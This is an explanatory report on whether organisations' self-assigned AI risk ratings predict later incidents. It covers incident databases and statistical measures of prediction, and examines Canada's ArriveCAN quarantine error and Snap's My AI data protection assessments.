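# Do developers' own risk ratings predict which AI systems later cause incidents?

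## What a self-rating is and how to test whether it predicts harm

A self-rating is a risk level or risk statement that an organisation assigns to its own system or project. For example, a government department might score its own benefits software, or a technology company might decide whether its own hiring tool belongs in a law's high-risk class. Lawmakers often attach duties to the rating, so that a high rating brings outside review or a need for approval, while a low one brings little. Self-rating is cheap, and the organisation usually knows its system better than an inspector would, but it also has a reason to choose a low rating. Testing whether self-ratings predict which systems will cause harm requires a record of later harm and a sound method of comparing the ratings with that record.

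Four versions of self-rating recur in law. In Canada, a federal department fills in a questionnaire about each automated decision system at the start of design and again before launch. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* converts the answers into one of four impact levels, which determine duties such as the type of peer review and the extent of human involvement. Under EU and UK data protection law, an organisation must write a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before processing personal data in a way likely to pose a high risk to people, and must consult the regulator if a high risk remains after its planned precautions. From December 2027, *Article 6* of the EU AI Act will let a provider (roughly, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name) decide before sale that a product in a listed sensitive area poses no significant risk. The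 provider is then exempt from the high-risk duties but must document its assessment and register the system. Under the US National Environmental Policy Act and the many laws modelled on it, an agency or project developer writes an environmental impact statement predicting a project's effects before the project is approved. The authorities must consider the predictions but can often approve a damaging project anyway.

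Sometimes the rater is not the developer. A Canadian department may rate software that a contractor wrote, and a hospital writing a DPIA may know little about how its supplier trained the model. The rater can therefore miss a risk out of ignorance, even with no motive to understate it.

### Severity, likelihood and legal category

A "high risk" rating can refer to severity, which is how bad the harm would be if it occurred, or to likelihood, which is how probable the harm is over some period. It can also refer to a legal category, a class of systems to which a law attaches duties.

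The Canadian levels are based mostly on severity. The Treasury Board of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* describes the effects of Level I decisions as often brief and reversible, and those of Level IV decisions as often irreversible and perpetual. These descriptions don't cover how frequently harm occurs. Software that helped decide asylum claims could deserve a high level even if it erred once in a million cases, while software for parking permits could deserve a low level even if it erred every week. Counting incidents would make both ratings look wrong. A fair test of a severity rating would measure how serious the incidents are when they happen, which a count alone doesn't show.

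Legal categories are even less like forecasts. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the Act's risk levels rest on an abstract assessment by the EU legislator and the Commission. The minimal-risk level covers whatever the other levels leave out. A company that classifies its product correctly has applied a rule to facts without predicting anything, so a later incident would not show that it misapplied the rule. The Article 6 exemption is a mixed case. The provider has to judge whether a "significant risk of harm" exists, but the listed grounds for claiming the exemption concern the system's function, such as performing a narrow procedural task, and a listed system that profiles people counts as high-risk even if its provider believes it is harmless.

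A test of prediction would ideally use developers' statements of how likely harm is, but these are scarce, partly for technical reasons. In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found no fully validated, systematic way to assess the severity and likelihood of harms from general-purpose AI, meaning models that can perform many different tasks. A developer that wanted to estimate the probability of harm from its product therefore had no agreed method for doing so.

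### Incidents and the people who record them

In essence, the definition that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published in May 2024 describes an incident as an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly causes harm. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* lists the harms that qualify: injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly have caused harm but did not is a hazard.

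Others define incidents differently, and as of July 2025 there was no consensus definition, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). In the AI Incident Database (AIID), which editors curate from volunteers' submissions, an incident is "an alleged harm or near harm event" involving an AI system (Atherton and McGregor, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, 2026). A third collection, the AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies repository (AIAAIC), includes only events that become public, as *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) notes, so a harm that nobody publicises does not count as an incident under its definition.

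The AIID and the OECD monitor both draw mainly on news reports. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) counted 1,460 incidents in the AIID, and 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the OECD monitor. The sixfold gap in incidents has a lot to do with method. At the AIID, 123 named people supplied 4,932 of 5,866 submissions, mostly by sending in articles they had read. Human editors then decide what counts as one event. The OECD uses a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day, and language models sort the AI-related stories into incidents, hazards and the rest. Its pipeline gathers articles about an event for only four days, so a court case or an analysis published a month later can be recorded as a new incident.

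Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between a harm and a database entry: the harm has to be detectable, someone has to recognise that AI was involved, a record has to survive, the record has to reach a person who reports it, the database has to pick the report up, and the report has to fit the database's scope. The losses multiply, so if each filter stopped half of what reached it, one harm in 64 would get through. In practice, some harms pass easily and others hardly ever do. If a chatbot's shocking reply to an American user goes viral and the company apologises, the incident is in the database within days. A credit-scoring model that marks down certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English may run for years, and the lender may replace it before anyone has identified the pattern.

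Contributors to AI incident databases submit only a very small fraction of the incidents that the media report, and almost all come from English-language outlets, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025). In discussing incidents involving children, *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) notes that slow harms such as emotional dependency or gradual persuasion rarely produce a single event to report. Press coverage can also increase as risk falls. In aviation, which has official investigators that AI lacks, fatal accidents became rarer between 1996 and 2017 while news coverage per accident rose, according to a study cited in *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026).

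The amount of harm each entry represents also varies. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AIID for chatbots encouraging, or failing to discourage, suicide or self-harm, and found two entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. They estimated that the 2024 entries represented two harms and the 2025 entries between 10,014 and 110,025, because a few entries summarised warnings or company statistics about large numbers of users. Researchers have tried to account for severity. MIT's *incident view*, for example, uses a language model to score each AIID incident across ten categories of harm, but those scores still depend on the same submitted reports.

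An incident database doesn't list the systems that ran without trouble or record how many people used each system, so it lacks the denominator needed to calculate incident rates. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers against presenting incident counts as comparative safety rates without a defensible measure of exposure, which is the opportunity for harm to occur. They add that a lack of records is not evidence that no incidents occurred.

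### Discrimination, calibration and coverage

"Did the rating predict the harm?" can mean at least three things, and a rating can do well on one and badly on another.

Discrimination, in the statistical sense, is how far high-rated systems go on to cause more incidents than low-rated ones. Suppose an organisation or a regulator holds ratings for H high-rated systems, of which h later have an incident, and for L low-rated systems, of which l do. The simplest measure is the ratio of the two rates:

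rate ratio = (h / H) ÷ (l / L)

A ratio of 1 means that the rating did not distinguish systems that had incidents from those that did not. When a rating has more than two levels, statisticians often prefer the c-statistic, which is the chance that a randomly chosen system with an incident had a higher rating than a randomly chosen system without one, counting a tie as half. Random ratings would score 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would score 1.

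Calibration is how closely stated probabilities of harm match the frequencies observed. If the raters gave every high-rated system a probability p, calibration in that group means that h / H comes out close to p. Over all N systems, with a stated probability for each, the usual summary is

observed-to-expected ratio = (h + l) ÷ (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N)

where 1 is right on average, above 1 means the raters expected too few incidents, and below 1 means they expected too many. A rating without a probability has no calibration to check. That rules out Canada's levels and the AI Act's categories, and most of what companies publish.

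Coverage is the share of incidents whose kind of harm the organisation had named or rated beforehand. If n incidents occur and the organisation had named the kind of harm in k of them, then

coverage = k / n

Coverage is the easiest of these measures to apply to AI companies today, because you can calculate it from documents that contain no risk levels or numbers. It is also the easiest to inflate. A company that lists every conceivable harm scores 100%, but readers can't learn from the list which ones to expect. Discrimination can't be inflated this way, because an organisation that rates everything high has no low-rated group to compare.

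### A worked example with 1,000 systems

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 AI systems followed for one year, developers rate 100 as high risk and 900 as low risk. Each system rated high has a 10% chance of an incident, and each system rated low has a 1% chance. On average, the high group produces 10 incidents and the low group produces 9. These ratings are as good as a two-level scale allows here. Systems rated high are ten times as likely to have an incident, and if the developers stated the chances as 10% and 1%, the ratings are perfectly calibrated.

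Even so, 9 of the 19 incidents come from systems that their makers rated low, because there are so many of these systems. The c-statistic is only about 0.72. With 2,000 low-rated systems instead of 900, two thirds of all incidents would come from the low group, even if every rating were accurate and honest. It would then be true that most harm came from "low-risk" AI, but we could not judge the raters from that fact.

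Three changes to the example, each realistic, alter what an observer would see.

| Situation | Recorded incidents, high-rated | Recorded incidents, low-rated | Rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate ratings, full records | 10 of 100 (10%) | 9 of 900 (1%) | 10 |
| Safeguards prevent 90% of incidents in the high group | 1 of 100 (1%) | 9 of 900 (1%) | 1 |
| Only a third of incidents in the low group reach the record | 10 of 100 (10%) | 3 of 900 (0.33%) | 30 |
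| Makers rate half of the high-risk systems low | 5 of 50 (10%) | 14 of 950 (1.5%) | 6.8 |

The second row of figures shows the safeguard effect, in which a high rating triggers precautions that prevent incidents, making the rating look wrong. Nine fewer incidents happen, and an analyst who saw only the outcomes would conclude that the ratings were worthless and that the makers had overstated the danger tenfold. Rules that tie precautions to ratings are meant to prevent incidents in this way. A Canadian project at level II or above, for instance, needs a published peer review before launch, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. Carrying out the measures that a level requires does not lower the level, so the rating describes the project before those precautions, while the incident record includes their effect.

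Near misses might show which harms precautions prevented, but the AIID mostly leaves them out. Under its editors' guidance, a robot that behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power counts as a near-harm event. A robot that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually doesn't, because the built-in safeguard contained the problem. Systems with better built-in safeguards therefore leave fewer near misses in the database.

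The safeguard effect is also a convenient excuse. If an organisation rates a system as high-risk and no harm follows, it can claim that its precautions worked, and the outcomes alone cannot refute this. The claim needs separate evidence, such as what precautions the organisation took and how often they were triggered.

The third situation in the table is the detection effect. People watch high-rated systems more closely, so more of their incidents enter the record, and a real tenfold difference appears thirtyfold. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) observes that, in the abuse figures AI companies and platforms publish, companies that invest more in detection find more violations. The EU AI Act's *Article 73* requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, so a provider that rates its product outside the high-risk class does not have that duty.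 Official records will tend to show incidents among high-risk systems partly because their providers must report them. In press-based records the bias could well run in the opposite direction, since journalists follow famous consumer products whatever their legal class.

These distortions can occur together. Suppose safeguards prevent 90% of incidents in the high group, and only a third of the low group's incidents are recorded. The record then shows 1 incident among the 100 systems in the high group and 3 among the 900 in the low group. This threefold difference in rates is believable, but it matches neither the tenfold difference in underlying risk nor the equal rates at which harm occurred.

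The last row shows the effect of underrating. Fourteen of the 19 incidents now come from the low group, but the rate ratio is still almost 7, which many analysts would consider decent. Discrimination is a poor way to detect underrating because the systems left in the high group are still dangerous and the extra incidents are spread among 950 others. These figures could result from optimism bias, a sincere tendency to expect fewer problems than occur, or from strategic underrating, which is choosing a lower rating than one believes is right in order to avoid cost, delay or scrutiny. Incident counts cannot distinguish the two, and the best evidence for doing so comes from older fields such as construction budgets and bank risk models.

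The example also assumes that all the systems are used equally. If each high-rated system served ten times as many people as each low-rated one, the tenfold difference per system would disappear when measured per person. A regulator could still use the ratings to decide where to send inspectors, but an individual user couldn't use them to tell which product was safer.

### The missing study, and the data it would need

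As of December 2026, no published study appears to have followed a set of individually self-rated AI systems and recorded each one's later incidents. The closest studies compare kinds of harm instead. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,901 incidents to company filings by type of risk, and *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compared the risks that developers describe in model documentation with recorded incidents in aggregate. Both help show whether developers describe the kinds of harm that occur, but neither can yield a rate ratio, which also requires data on the systems that caused no incidents. *RiskNet* (2026), a large news-based collection, gives each incident a risk level, but a classification pipeline assigned those levels after the event, so they don't reflect what the developers expected.

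A direct study would need a complete list of rated systems, including those with low ratings, with each rating dated before launch. Starting from incidents would leave out the systems that had none, so the study couldn't calculate incident rates. The list would also need version histories, because a product can change so much under the same name that a 2024 rating may not describe the software involved in a 2026 incident. Each system would need an identifier that also appears in the incident record. At present, researchers have to infer the link from a product or company name in a news story, and the story often names neither the model nor the organisation that deployed it.

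For every system, the researchers would want a measure of use and a log of which precautions were taken and when each was triggered. To deal with the detection effect, they would have to look equally hard for incidents in high-rated and low-rated systems, perhaps by auditing a random sample of low-rated systems rather than waiting for complaints. To find underrating, they would need a second rating of at least some systems from people with the same documents and no stake in the answer.

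Testing whether ratings predict incidents requires a large sample. In the invented example, with 10 incidents against 9, the 95% confidence interval for the rate ratio runs from about 4 to 24. Even with perfect records, a thousand systems would show that the ratings had some predictive value but leave it very unclear how much. If the true difference were twofold instead of tenfold, with the same split between the groups and the same 1% rate among low-rated systems, the study would need roughly 10,000 systems for an 80% chance of detecting it.

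To tell whether safeguards are preventing incidents or the rating is useless, we need to compare systems of similar risk that have different safeguards. Canada's scoring allows a limited comparison of this kind. A project that scores 50% of the maximum is in Level II, and one that scores 51% is in Level III. The two are nearly alike in risk, but the second carries heavier duties, so a lower incident rate just above the line would be evidence that the duties work. The comparison fails if departments adjust their answers to stay below the line. An unusually large number of scores at 49% and 50% would suggest that they do, which would itself be a useful finding.

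The EU may eventually supply better data, since providers that claim the Article 6 exemption will have to register their systems. That would give researchers a rare list of products whose makers have formally judged them not to be high-risk. Researchers would still lack incident data for those products, because Article 73 does not require their providers to report incidents. Reports on high-risk systems will exist, but they go to national authorities, and Mengesha and colleagues found no mandate for anyone to consolidate them or share them with the public.

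## Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment and the ArriveCAN quarantine error

Canadian departments publish their answers to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment along with the points for each answer, so an outsider can recompute the rating. During the COVID-19 pandemic, people entering Canada submitted their travel and vaccination details through an app called ArriveCAN. In October 2021, the country's Public Health Agency used the assessment to rate the app's automated reading of vaccination proofs at Level II of four. Eight months later, a new version of ArriveCAN began mistakenly telling vaccinated travellers to quarantine, and an official investigation later examined the app.

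### How answers become a level

The questionnaire produces two scores. The raw impact score adds up points for risk factors, such as the kind of decision, the data involved and how long the effects will last. The mitigation score adds up points for precautions, such as bias testing, audit trails and a way to challenge decisions. As of May 2026, the questionnaire had 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points and 41 mitigation questions worth up to 77.

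The mitigation score has no effect until it reaches 80% of its maximum, at which point the raw score falls by 15%. The level depends on what remains, as a share of the maximum:

current score = raw impact score × 0.85 if the mitigation score is at least 80% of its maximum, and the raw impact score otherwise

impact percentage = current score ÷ maximum raw impact score × 100

The deduction changes a project's level only when its raw score is near a boundary. A raw score of 29% drops to 25%, which moves the project from Level II to Level I, but a raw score of 35% drops to 30%, which is still Level II.

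The score measures harm only loosely. Questions about data are worth up to 55 points, slightly more than the 52 for questions about impact. A department that doesn't know an answer must pick the option with the lowest score, so ignorance about a contractor's software can lower the rating.

As the Treasury Board of Canada's directive stood in April 2024, these were some of the main duties at each level:

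| Level | Impact percentage | Expert review | Final decision | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | None | No human involvement required | None |
| II | 26–50% | At least one expert | No human involvement required | None |
| III | 51–75% | At least two experts | A person must make it | Deputy head of the department |
| IV | 76–100% | At least two experts | A person must make it | Treasury Board |

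Departments can publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal instead of consulting experts. At every level, they must test for bias, monitor outcomes and provide a route for appeals. From Level II upwards, they must also tell people that they use automation, analyse the effects by gender and other identity factors, and give an explanation to anyone refused a benefit.

### An employment insurance model that scored 30

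When new information arrives about a claim for unemployment benefits, an official has to recalculate the claim. According to Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, about 300,000 of these recalculations have come in each year since 2013, and the number passed 1.7 million during the pandemic. The department trained a machine learning model to predict whether recalculating an old claim would raise, lower or not change the benefit. It planned to close the "no change" cases so that officers could concentrate on the others.

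The department's answers earned these points:

| Answers | Points |
|---|---|
| The system uses personal information, in decisions about the same people | 6 |
| The data come from several sources | 4 |
| The system connects to other IT systems | 4 |
| Security class, control and collection of the data | 4 |
| Without the system, the service would be slow or inefficient | 2 |
| The decision concerns social assistance | 1 |
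| The system assists an officer (partial automation) | 2 |
| Effects are reversible and brief | 2 |
| "Little to no impact" on rights, dignity, health, finances and the environment | 5 |
| **Raw impact score** | **30** |

The department used version 0.10.0 of the questionnaire, which has maximums of 126 risk points and 46 mitigation points. The impact percentage is therefore 30 ÷ 126, or 24%, which is Level I. The mitigation score of 29 is 63% of its maximum, too low to qualify for the deduction. The deduction would not have changed the rating anyway, because Level I is the lowest level.

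Eighteen of the 30 points come from questions about data. Nearly all the answers about effects on people are the mildest available, which is debatable. The department expected little or no effect on people's economic interests, although it described the worst case as the model filing a claim under "no change" when the claimant is owed a higher benefit. Officers check a random sample of the closed claims and recalculate any claim that a claimant asks about, but claimants who don't know they were owed more have little reason to ask.

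The assessment also says the model is 90% accurate in identifying "no change" claims, but doesn't make clear what that means. It could mean that one in ten of the claims the model closes should have led to a change, in which case some people are losing money. Or the model may recognise nine in ten of the claims that need no change and pass the rest to officers, so that its errors only add to officers' work.

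Three more points would have raised the model's score to 26%, which is in Level II and would have required an expert review. A second assessment shows how easily a department can reach Level II. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada uses software to sort work permit applications and approve the eligibility of routine ones. The software cannot refuse anyone or recommend a refusal, and officers make every final decision. Even so, the department answered in its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023) that the stakes were very high (4 points), that the area was under intense public scrutiny (3 points) and that the system's assessments required judgement or discretion (4 points). The system scored 52 points in total, or 41%, which put it in Level II.

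Employment and Social Development Canada had answered "no" to all three questions, and a "yes" to any one would have moved its model up a level. People could reasonably disagree about whether the stakes are very high for someone living on unemployment benefits, so two careful teams could give the same system different levels. A difference in level between two departments may therefore reflect how cautiously each one answers, which makes it harder to use the levels to compare the systems' risks.

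The points also depend on answers that the tool doesn't check against each other. In the employment insurance assessment, the department said that the model interfaces with other IT systems, but later said that its information stays in a closed system with no connections to other systems. These answers are hard to reconcile. The second earned a mitigation point, which didn't change the impact level.

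The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* takes at least 35 minutes to complete, according to its start page. The Treasury Board has a team that offers optional help, Kate Kaye reported in *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*, published by the World Privacy Forum in August 2024. An official on the team told her that the assessments had improved over five years but were uneven in quality, and suggested that departments that consulted the team tended to produce more robust ones.

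### Why border officers could not correct the error

The Public Health Agency of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2021) covered ArriveCAN's use of text recognition to scan proofs of vaccination. The agency expected mistakes to do little harm because, if the app failed to recognise a traveller's proof, a border officer would inspect the document by hand and decide whether the person had to quarantine. The assessment therefore said the effect of the app's output would be "both reversible and brief in duration", as quoted in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Erroneous quarantine notifications from ArriveCAN* (2023). This reasoning contributed to the Level II rating.

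The Canada Border Services Agency, which ran the app, released version 3.0 on 28 June 2022. Fully vaccinated travellers were exempt from the 14-day quarantine then in force, but some of them received orders to quarantine anyway. The Commissioner's report traces the failure through two separate computer programs:

1. ArriveCAN worked out whether a traveller was exempt and stored the answer in a field called "quarantine_exempted". The field started as "false", and the app should have changed it to "true" for anyone with a valid proof of vaccination.
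2. On Apple devices, some people selected the travellers for a trip, saved the form and came back later to finish it. For them, version 3.0 never calculated the answer, and the field stayed at "false".
3. At the border, the officer opened the traveller's file in a different program, the Contact Trace Desktop App. This program did not display ArriveCAN's field. It made its own assessment, which correctly showed the traveller as vaccinated and exempt.
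4. ArriveCAN's field would update only if the officer changed something in the desktop program. The officer saw nothing wrong and so changed nothing.
5. ArriveCAN sent notifications and emails to everyone whose field still read "false", telling them to quarantine and report on their health or risk a fine of up to $5,000. The Public Health Agency received the same wrong value, and its staff could telephone people who didn't respond.

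About 10,200 people received these messages, although officers had correctly concluded that they did not need to quarantine and had not told them to. The system was designed to send air passengers to an officer whenever ArriveCAN determined that they had to quarantine, so the human check took place but had no effect on the messages.

The Public Health Agency had imagined a case in which a traveller's proof of vaccination was not recognised. The officer would probably have corrected that record in the desktop program, which would have updated ArriveCAN. The check could catch errors that appeared on the officer's screen, but it missed this one because the error existed only in ArriveCAN.

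### The Privacy Commissioner's findings and the agency's reply

Canada's Privacy Act requires federal institutions to take all reasonable steps to keep personal information accurate when they use it to make decisions about people. In May 2023, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada found that the border agency had broken this rule by not testing rigorously enough for the errors that would hurt people most, not making sure that human intervention worked, and taking too long to correct the mistake.

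The agency disagreed. It had run more than 1,800 test cases on version 3.0, plus over 2,700 regression tests, which check that new code has not broken old functions. It argued that nobody can find every error before a release, and that "reasonableness cannot be equated to perfection". It also cited the pressure of the pandemic, when emergency orders changed every 30 or 60 days and the agency produced 177 further releases across three platforms in two and a half years.

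The Commissioner accepted that perfect testing is impossible, but the agency had not shown that returning to a saved form on an Apple device was unusual. It also had not identified any urgent rule change that led to the error, which came more than two years after the app's launch. The Commissioner expected the agency to identify the mistakes that would do the most damage and test for those first, and a false quarantine order is an obvious candidate.

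The agency also knew that such orders were possible. Since at least 27 April 2022, its contact page had offered a form for people who received quarantine notifications despite qualifying as fully vaccinated. Since May, telephone staff had been telling such callers to ignore the messages and explain their situation if a public health officer called. The agency said complaints led it to identify the new fault on 14 July. It fixed the app by 20 July, and affected travellers received an email on 26 July. Only 0.5% of submissions during those weeks contained the error, and the Commissioner accepted that passive monitoring would probably have missed it.

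The Commissioner also said that for human intervention to be effective, an identifiable person should take some positive action, such as selecting an option or signing a form, and only that action should trigger the consequences. ArriveCAN instead sent out quarantine orders unless an officer changed something. A developer can check for this default before launch by following a few test cases from the app to the officer's screen to the final message.

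The agency later added 100 regression tests for the form's "save" feature. It first refused to correct the false records because the border measures had ended and it no longer used the data, but on 30 May 2023 it told the Commissioner that it had corrected them.

### Whether the rating was wrong

A Level II rating allows for some harm. The directive describes the effects of Level II decisions as moderate, and often likely to be reversible and short-term. A mistaken two-week quarantine roughly fits that description, although the person quarantined cannot recover the lost time. The rating is defensible on severity alone, but the Public Health Agency reached it partly by relying on a check that failed.

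The scoring method counts precautions in the mitigation score, which can reduce the raw score by at most 15%. The agency instead considered the officer's check when it judged how serious and lasting the effects would be. A precaution counted this way can lower the raw score directly, without any evidence that it works.

Lowering a system's rating because of a precaution can also remove the duty to keep that precaution. The directive requires a person to make the final decision only at Levels III and IV. The officer's presence helped keep ArriveCAN at Level II, where the directive did not require an officer to make that decision.

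The mitigation questions would not necessarily have exposed the problem either. ArriveCAN had a working override, but officers could not see when they needed it. The employment insurance department earned two points for saying that people could override its model's decisions and one for logging the overrides. No question in that assessment covers whether a reviewer can see what the system has concluded, or whether the reviewer's decision reaches the part of the system that acts on it.

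In other respects, the case is a poor test of the rating. The assessment was about scanning vaccination proofs, but the fault was an ordinary programming error in how the app handled a saved form, unrelated to machine learning. The app had also changed in the meantime. According to the release history from the Canada Border Services Agency (2022), it added saved traveller profiles in November 2021 and advance registration for arrival testing in December, months before version 3.0.

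The directive requires an assessment before launch and an update whenever a system's functions change. A witness told a parliamentary committee that the only ArriveCAN assessment they knew of came a year and a half after the app was introduced, and that the government then released updates through the app store without reassessing them (testimony on openparliament.ca). By this account, the assessment came too late to influence the original design and was out of date by the time of the error.

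A new assessment before version 3.0 might well have produced the same impact level, because the team would have faced much the same questions and presumably still believed that officers decided who had to quarantine. Finding the flaw required someone, such as an expert reviewer, to follow the data between the two programs, which a scoring form cannot do.

The assessment does reasonably well on coverage. The Public Health Agency had considered that the app might fail to recognise a vaccinated traveller's status, which is close to what happened, but it relied on the wrong remedy. The case offers no evidence on discrimination, because one incident can't show whether Level II systems go wrong more often than Level I systems.

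### Too few published ratings to compare

According to Kaye, departments had published only 22 assessments by August 2024, five years after the directive took effect, and nearly half of them concerned systems at the immigration department. If one in ten of the 22 systems later had an incident, researchers would have about two incidents with which to compare four impact levels.

In November 2025, the Canadian government released its first register of federal AI, which lists 409 systems at 42 organisations. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) coded how each entry described the system's data, its uncertainty and the role of the people using it. They found few completed impact assessments. They also cite a separate tracker at Western University, in which only 4% of 303 automated tools had a publicly available government assessment.

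The 96% figure is not a rate of non-compliance, because the directive applies only to systems that make or support administrative decisions about clients. A department that uses AI to translate its own memos, for example, doesn't need a rating. Das and colleagues found that about 86% of the registered systems were for government employees, but the directive can still apply to those tools. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, it covers systems that help an officer decide, even when the officer makes the final decision. To measure compliance, researchers would first have to establish which of the 409 systems the directive covers, and the entries often lack the detail to do so.

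The register also gives little help in judging whether people will catch a system's errors. One entry describes a border agency tool that searches many datasets and flags high-risk travellers and goods. The tool draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system in the register. Das and colleagues found almost nothing in the entry about how officers review or interpret the flags. After ArriveCAN, an outsider would most want to know whether a flag is a suggestion or automatically triggers a search, and whether an officer who disagrees can clear it, but a reader cannot tell from the entry.

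The register is also not a complete list of systems, which a study would need to calculate incident rates. Das and colleagues could not find Chinook, a tool that the immigration department has used to process visa, study permit and work permit applications, under that name. According to the OECD, the government compiled this early version of the register partly from published impact assessments. Systems with published ratings were therefore more likely to appear in it, and a study that relied on it could miss some systems that their departments never rated.

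## Risk assessments for two chatbots on social networks: Snap's My AI and X's Grok

Companies rarely publish their own risk assessments, so outsiders tend to learn about them only when a regulator intervenes, as happened with two chatbots on social networks. Snap, the company behind Snapchat, launched a chatbot called My AI in February 2023 and wrote five versions of a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) for it. X, formerly Twitter, added Grok, a chatbot from its affiliate xAI. EU and UK regulators are investigating whether X properly assessed the risks before people used Grok to make sexualised images of real adults and children.

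### What a DPIA must contain

The duty to write a DPIA falls on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use people's personal data. My AI runs on OpenAI's language models, but Snap decides what data to send to OpenAI and for what purpose, so Snap had to write the assessment. Article 35 of the UK General Data Protection Regulation requires four parts:

- a systematic description of what the organisation will do with the data, and why
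- an assessment of whether this is necessary and proportionate
- an assessment of the risks to people's rights and freedoms
- the precautions the organisation plans to take against those risks

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, recommends scoring each risk for likelihood and severity, listing the precautions, and then scoring the residual risk that remains with those precautions in place. Article 36 requires the organisation to consult the ICO before going ahead if the residual risk is high, but if it is medium or low, the organisation doesn't have to show the assessment to anyone unless the ICO asks for it.

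A lot therefore depends on the residual score, which the organisation sets itself. In Canada's questionnaire, precautions can lower a project's score by at most 15%. A DPIA has no such limit, so a company that is confident enough in its precautions can lower a risk's rating from high to low.

### Four versions that rated the risk to teenagers as high

Snap began considering a generative AI feature in January 2023. It dated its first DPIA 24 February and launched My AI three days later for subscribers to Snapchat+, its paid tier. A second version of the DPIA followed on 13 April, six days before all UK users got the chatbot, and two more followed in May. According to the ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024), Snap rated harm to users aged 13 to 17 as probable, its severity as significant and the overall risk as high in all four versions. It also rated the residual risk as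 high, marked it as "accepted" and did not consult the ICO.

In the seven weeks when only subscribers had My AI, about 35.5% of its daily UK users were aged 13 to 17, compared with about a quarter of daily Snapchat+ subscribers. In April, when Snap opened the chatbot to everyone, teenagers made up about 13% of its monthly users.

The ICO saw the entry only because it insisted on seeing the DPIAs. Snap had asked for a meeting in March, but the meeting took place on 20 April, the day after the full launch. When the ICO asked informally for the DPIA, Snap declined, calling it a "live document" that it was still updating. The ICO formally demanded it on 19 May. Snap sent the fourth version a week later, then redacted copies of the first three, and unredacted copies of all four on 5 June.

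On 6 October 2023, the ICO issued Snap a preliminary enforcement notice, which warns a company of an order the regulator may make. The proposed order would stop Snap from using UK users' data for My AI until it had written an adequate DPIA. The ICO's *UK Information Commissioner issues preliminary enforcement notice against Snap* (2023) stressed that the findings were provisional and reported that Snapchat had 21 million monthly users in the UK at the time of the May DPIAs.

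The ICO provisionally found fault with all four parts of the assessment. Snap had not clearly described how it used people's data, particularly for advertising, or considered how generative AI might change what they shared. It had not assessed the risks of targeting advertisements at teenagers, of handling sensitive data on a large scale, or of users failing to understand the technology.

The precautions were also weak. In the first two versions, Snap wrote that the risks would be "compounded" for teenagers but listed no measures specifically for them. In the first three, it relied on a pop-up notice telling users not to share confidential or sensitive information. In May, Snap moved that instruction from the notice to a support page without explaining why.

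The ICO's other objection was that Snap had recorded a high residual risk and failed to consult. Snap replied that the entry was a mistake. A senior executive said in a signed witness statement that staff had agreed on "medium" at meetings between 22 and 24 February, but that the first DPIA recorded this incorrectly and the team copied the error into later versions without noticing. The ICO accepted the explanation, although it noted inconsistencies in Snap's account and observed that Snap had repeated an important error four times in a process it called "careful, thorough and rigorous".

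Snap's conduct gives some support to its claim that the "high" entry was a mistake. It gave the ICO the fourth version with that entry in place, although changing one word would have hidden the problem, which looks more like carelessness than concealment. But a company that had believed the risk was high would also have had good reason to call the entry a mistake once the regulator pointed out what it implied. The evidence the ICO published doesn't settle which explanation is right. A researcher who collected the first four DPIAs would conclude that Snap launched despite foreseeing a high risk to teenagers, while one who collected only the fifth would conclude that it foresaw a moderate risk.

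### What the fifth version changed

Snap sent the ICO a fifth DPIA on 22 November 2023. It described step by step what Snap, OpenAI and Microsoft (which supplied advertisements for My AI) did with users' data. Snap assessed seven general risks and then went through the 15 principles of the ICO's code on designing online services for children. It gave reasons for its ratings and explained why it had rejected other precautions. The ICO called the earlier risk assessments "cursory" and noted that they contained only single-word conclusions.

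The ICO's decision reports these ratings from the fifth version:

| Risk | Likelihood | Severity | Before precautions | After precautions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teenagers see age-inappropriate content, including advertisements | Probable | Significant | High | Medium |
| Teenagers don't understand how My AI uses their data | Probable | Significant | High | Low |
| Profiling harms vulnerable teenagers | Remote | Significant | Medium | Low |
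| Users share sensitive data, which could then leak | Probable | Significant | Medium | Medium |

Snap rated the risks in the first two rows high and the one in the last row medium, although it labeled all three "probable" and "significant". A scoring matrix should give the same rating for the same inputs. Perhaps "probable" in the last row refers to users sharing sensitive data, which is harmless unless someone misuses it. If so, the likelihood column mixes the chance of harm with the chance of an event that might lead to harm, which makes the ratings hard to compare even within one document.

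Some of the changes affected the product. Snap released a revised pop-up notice in December 2023, and by February 2024 parents could switch off My AI on a teenager's account. Snap also described how it told OpenAI whether a user was under 18 so that the chatbot would answer appropriately.

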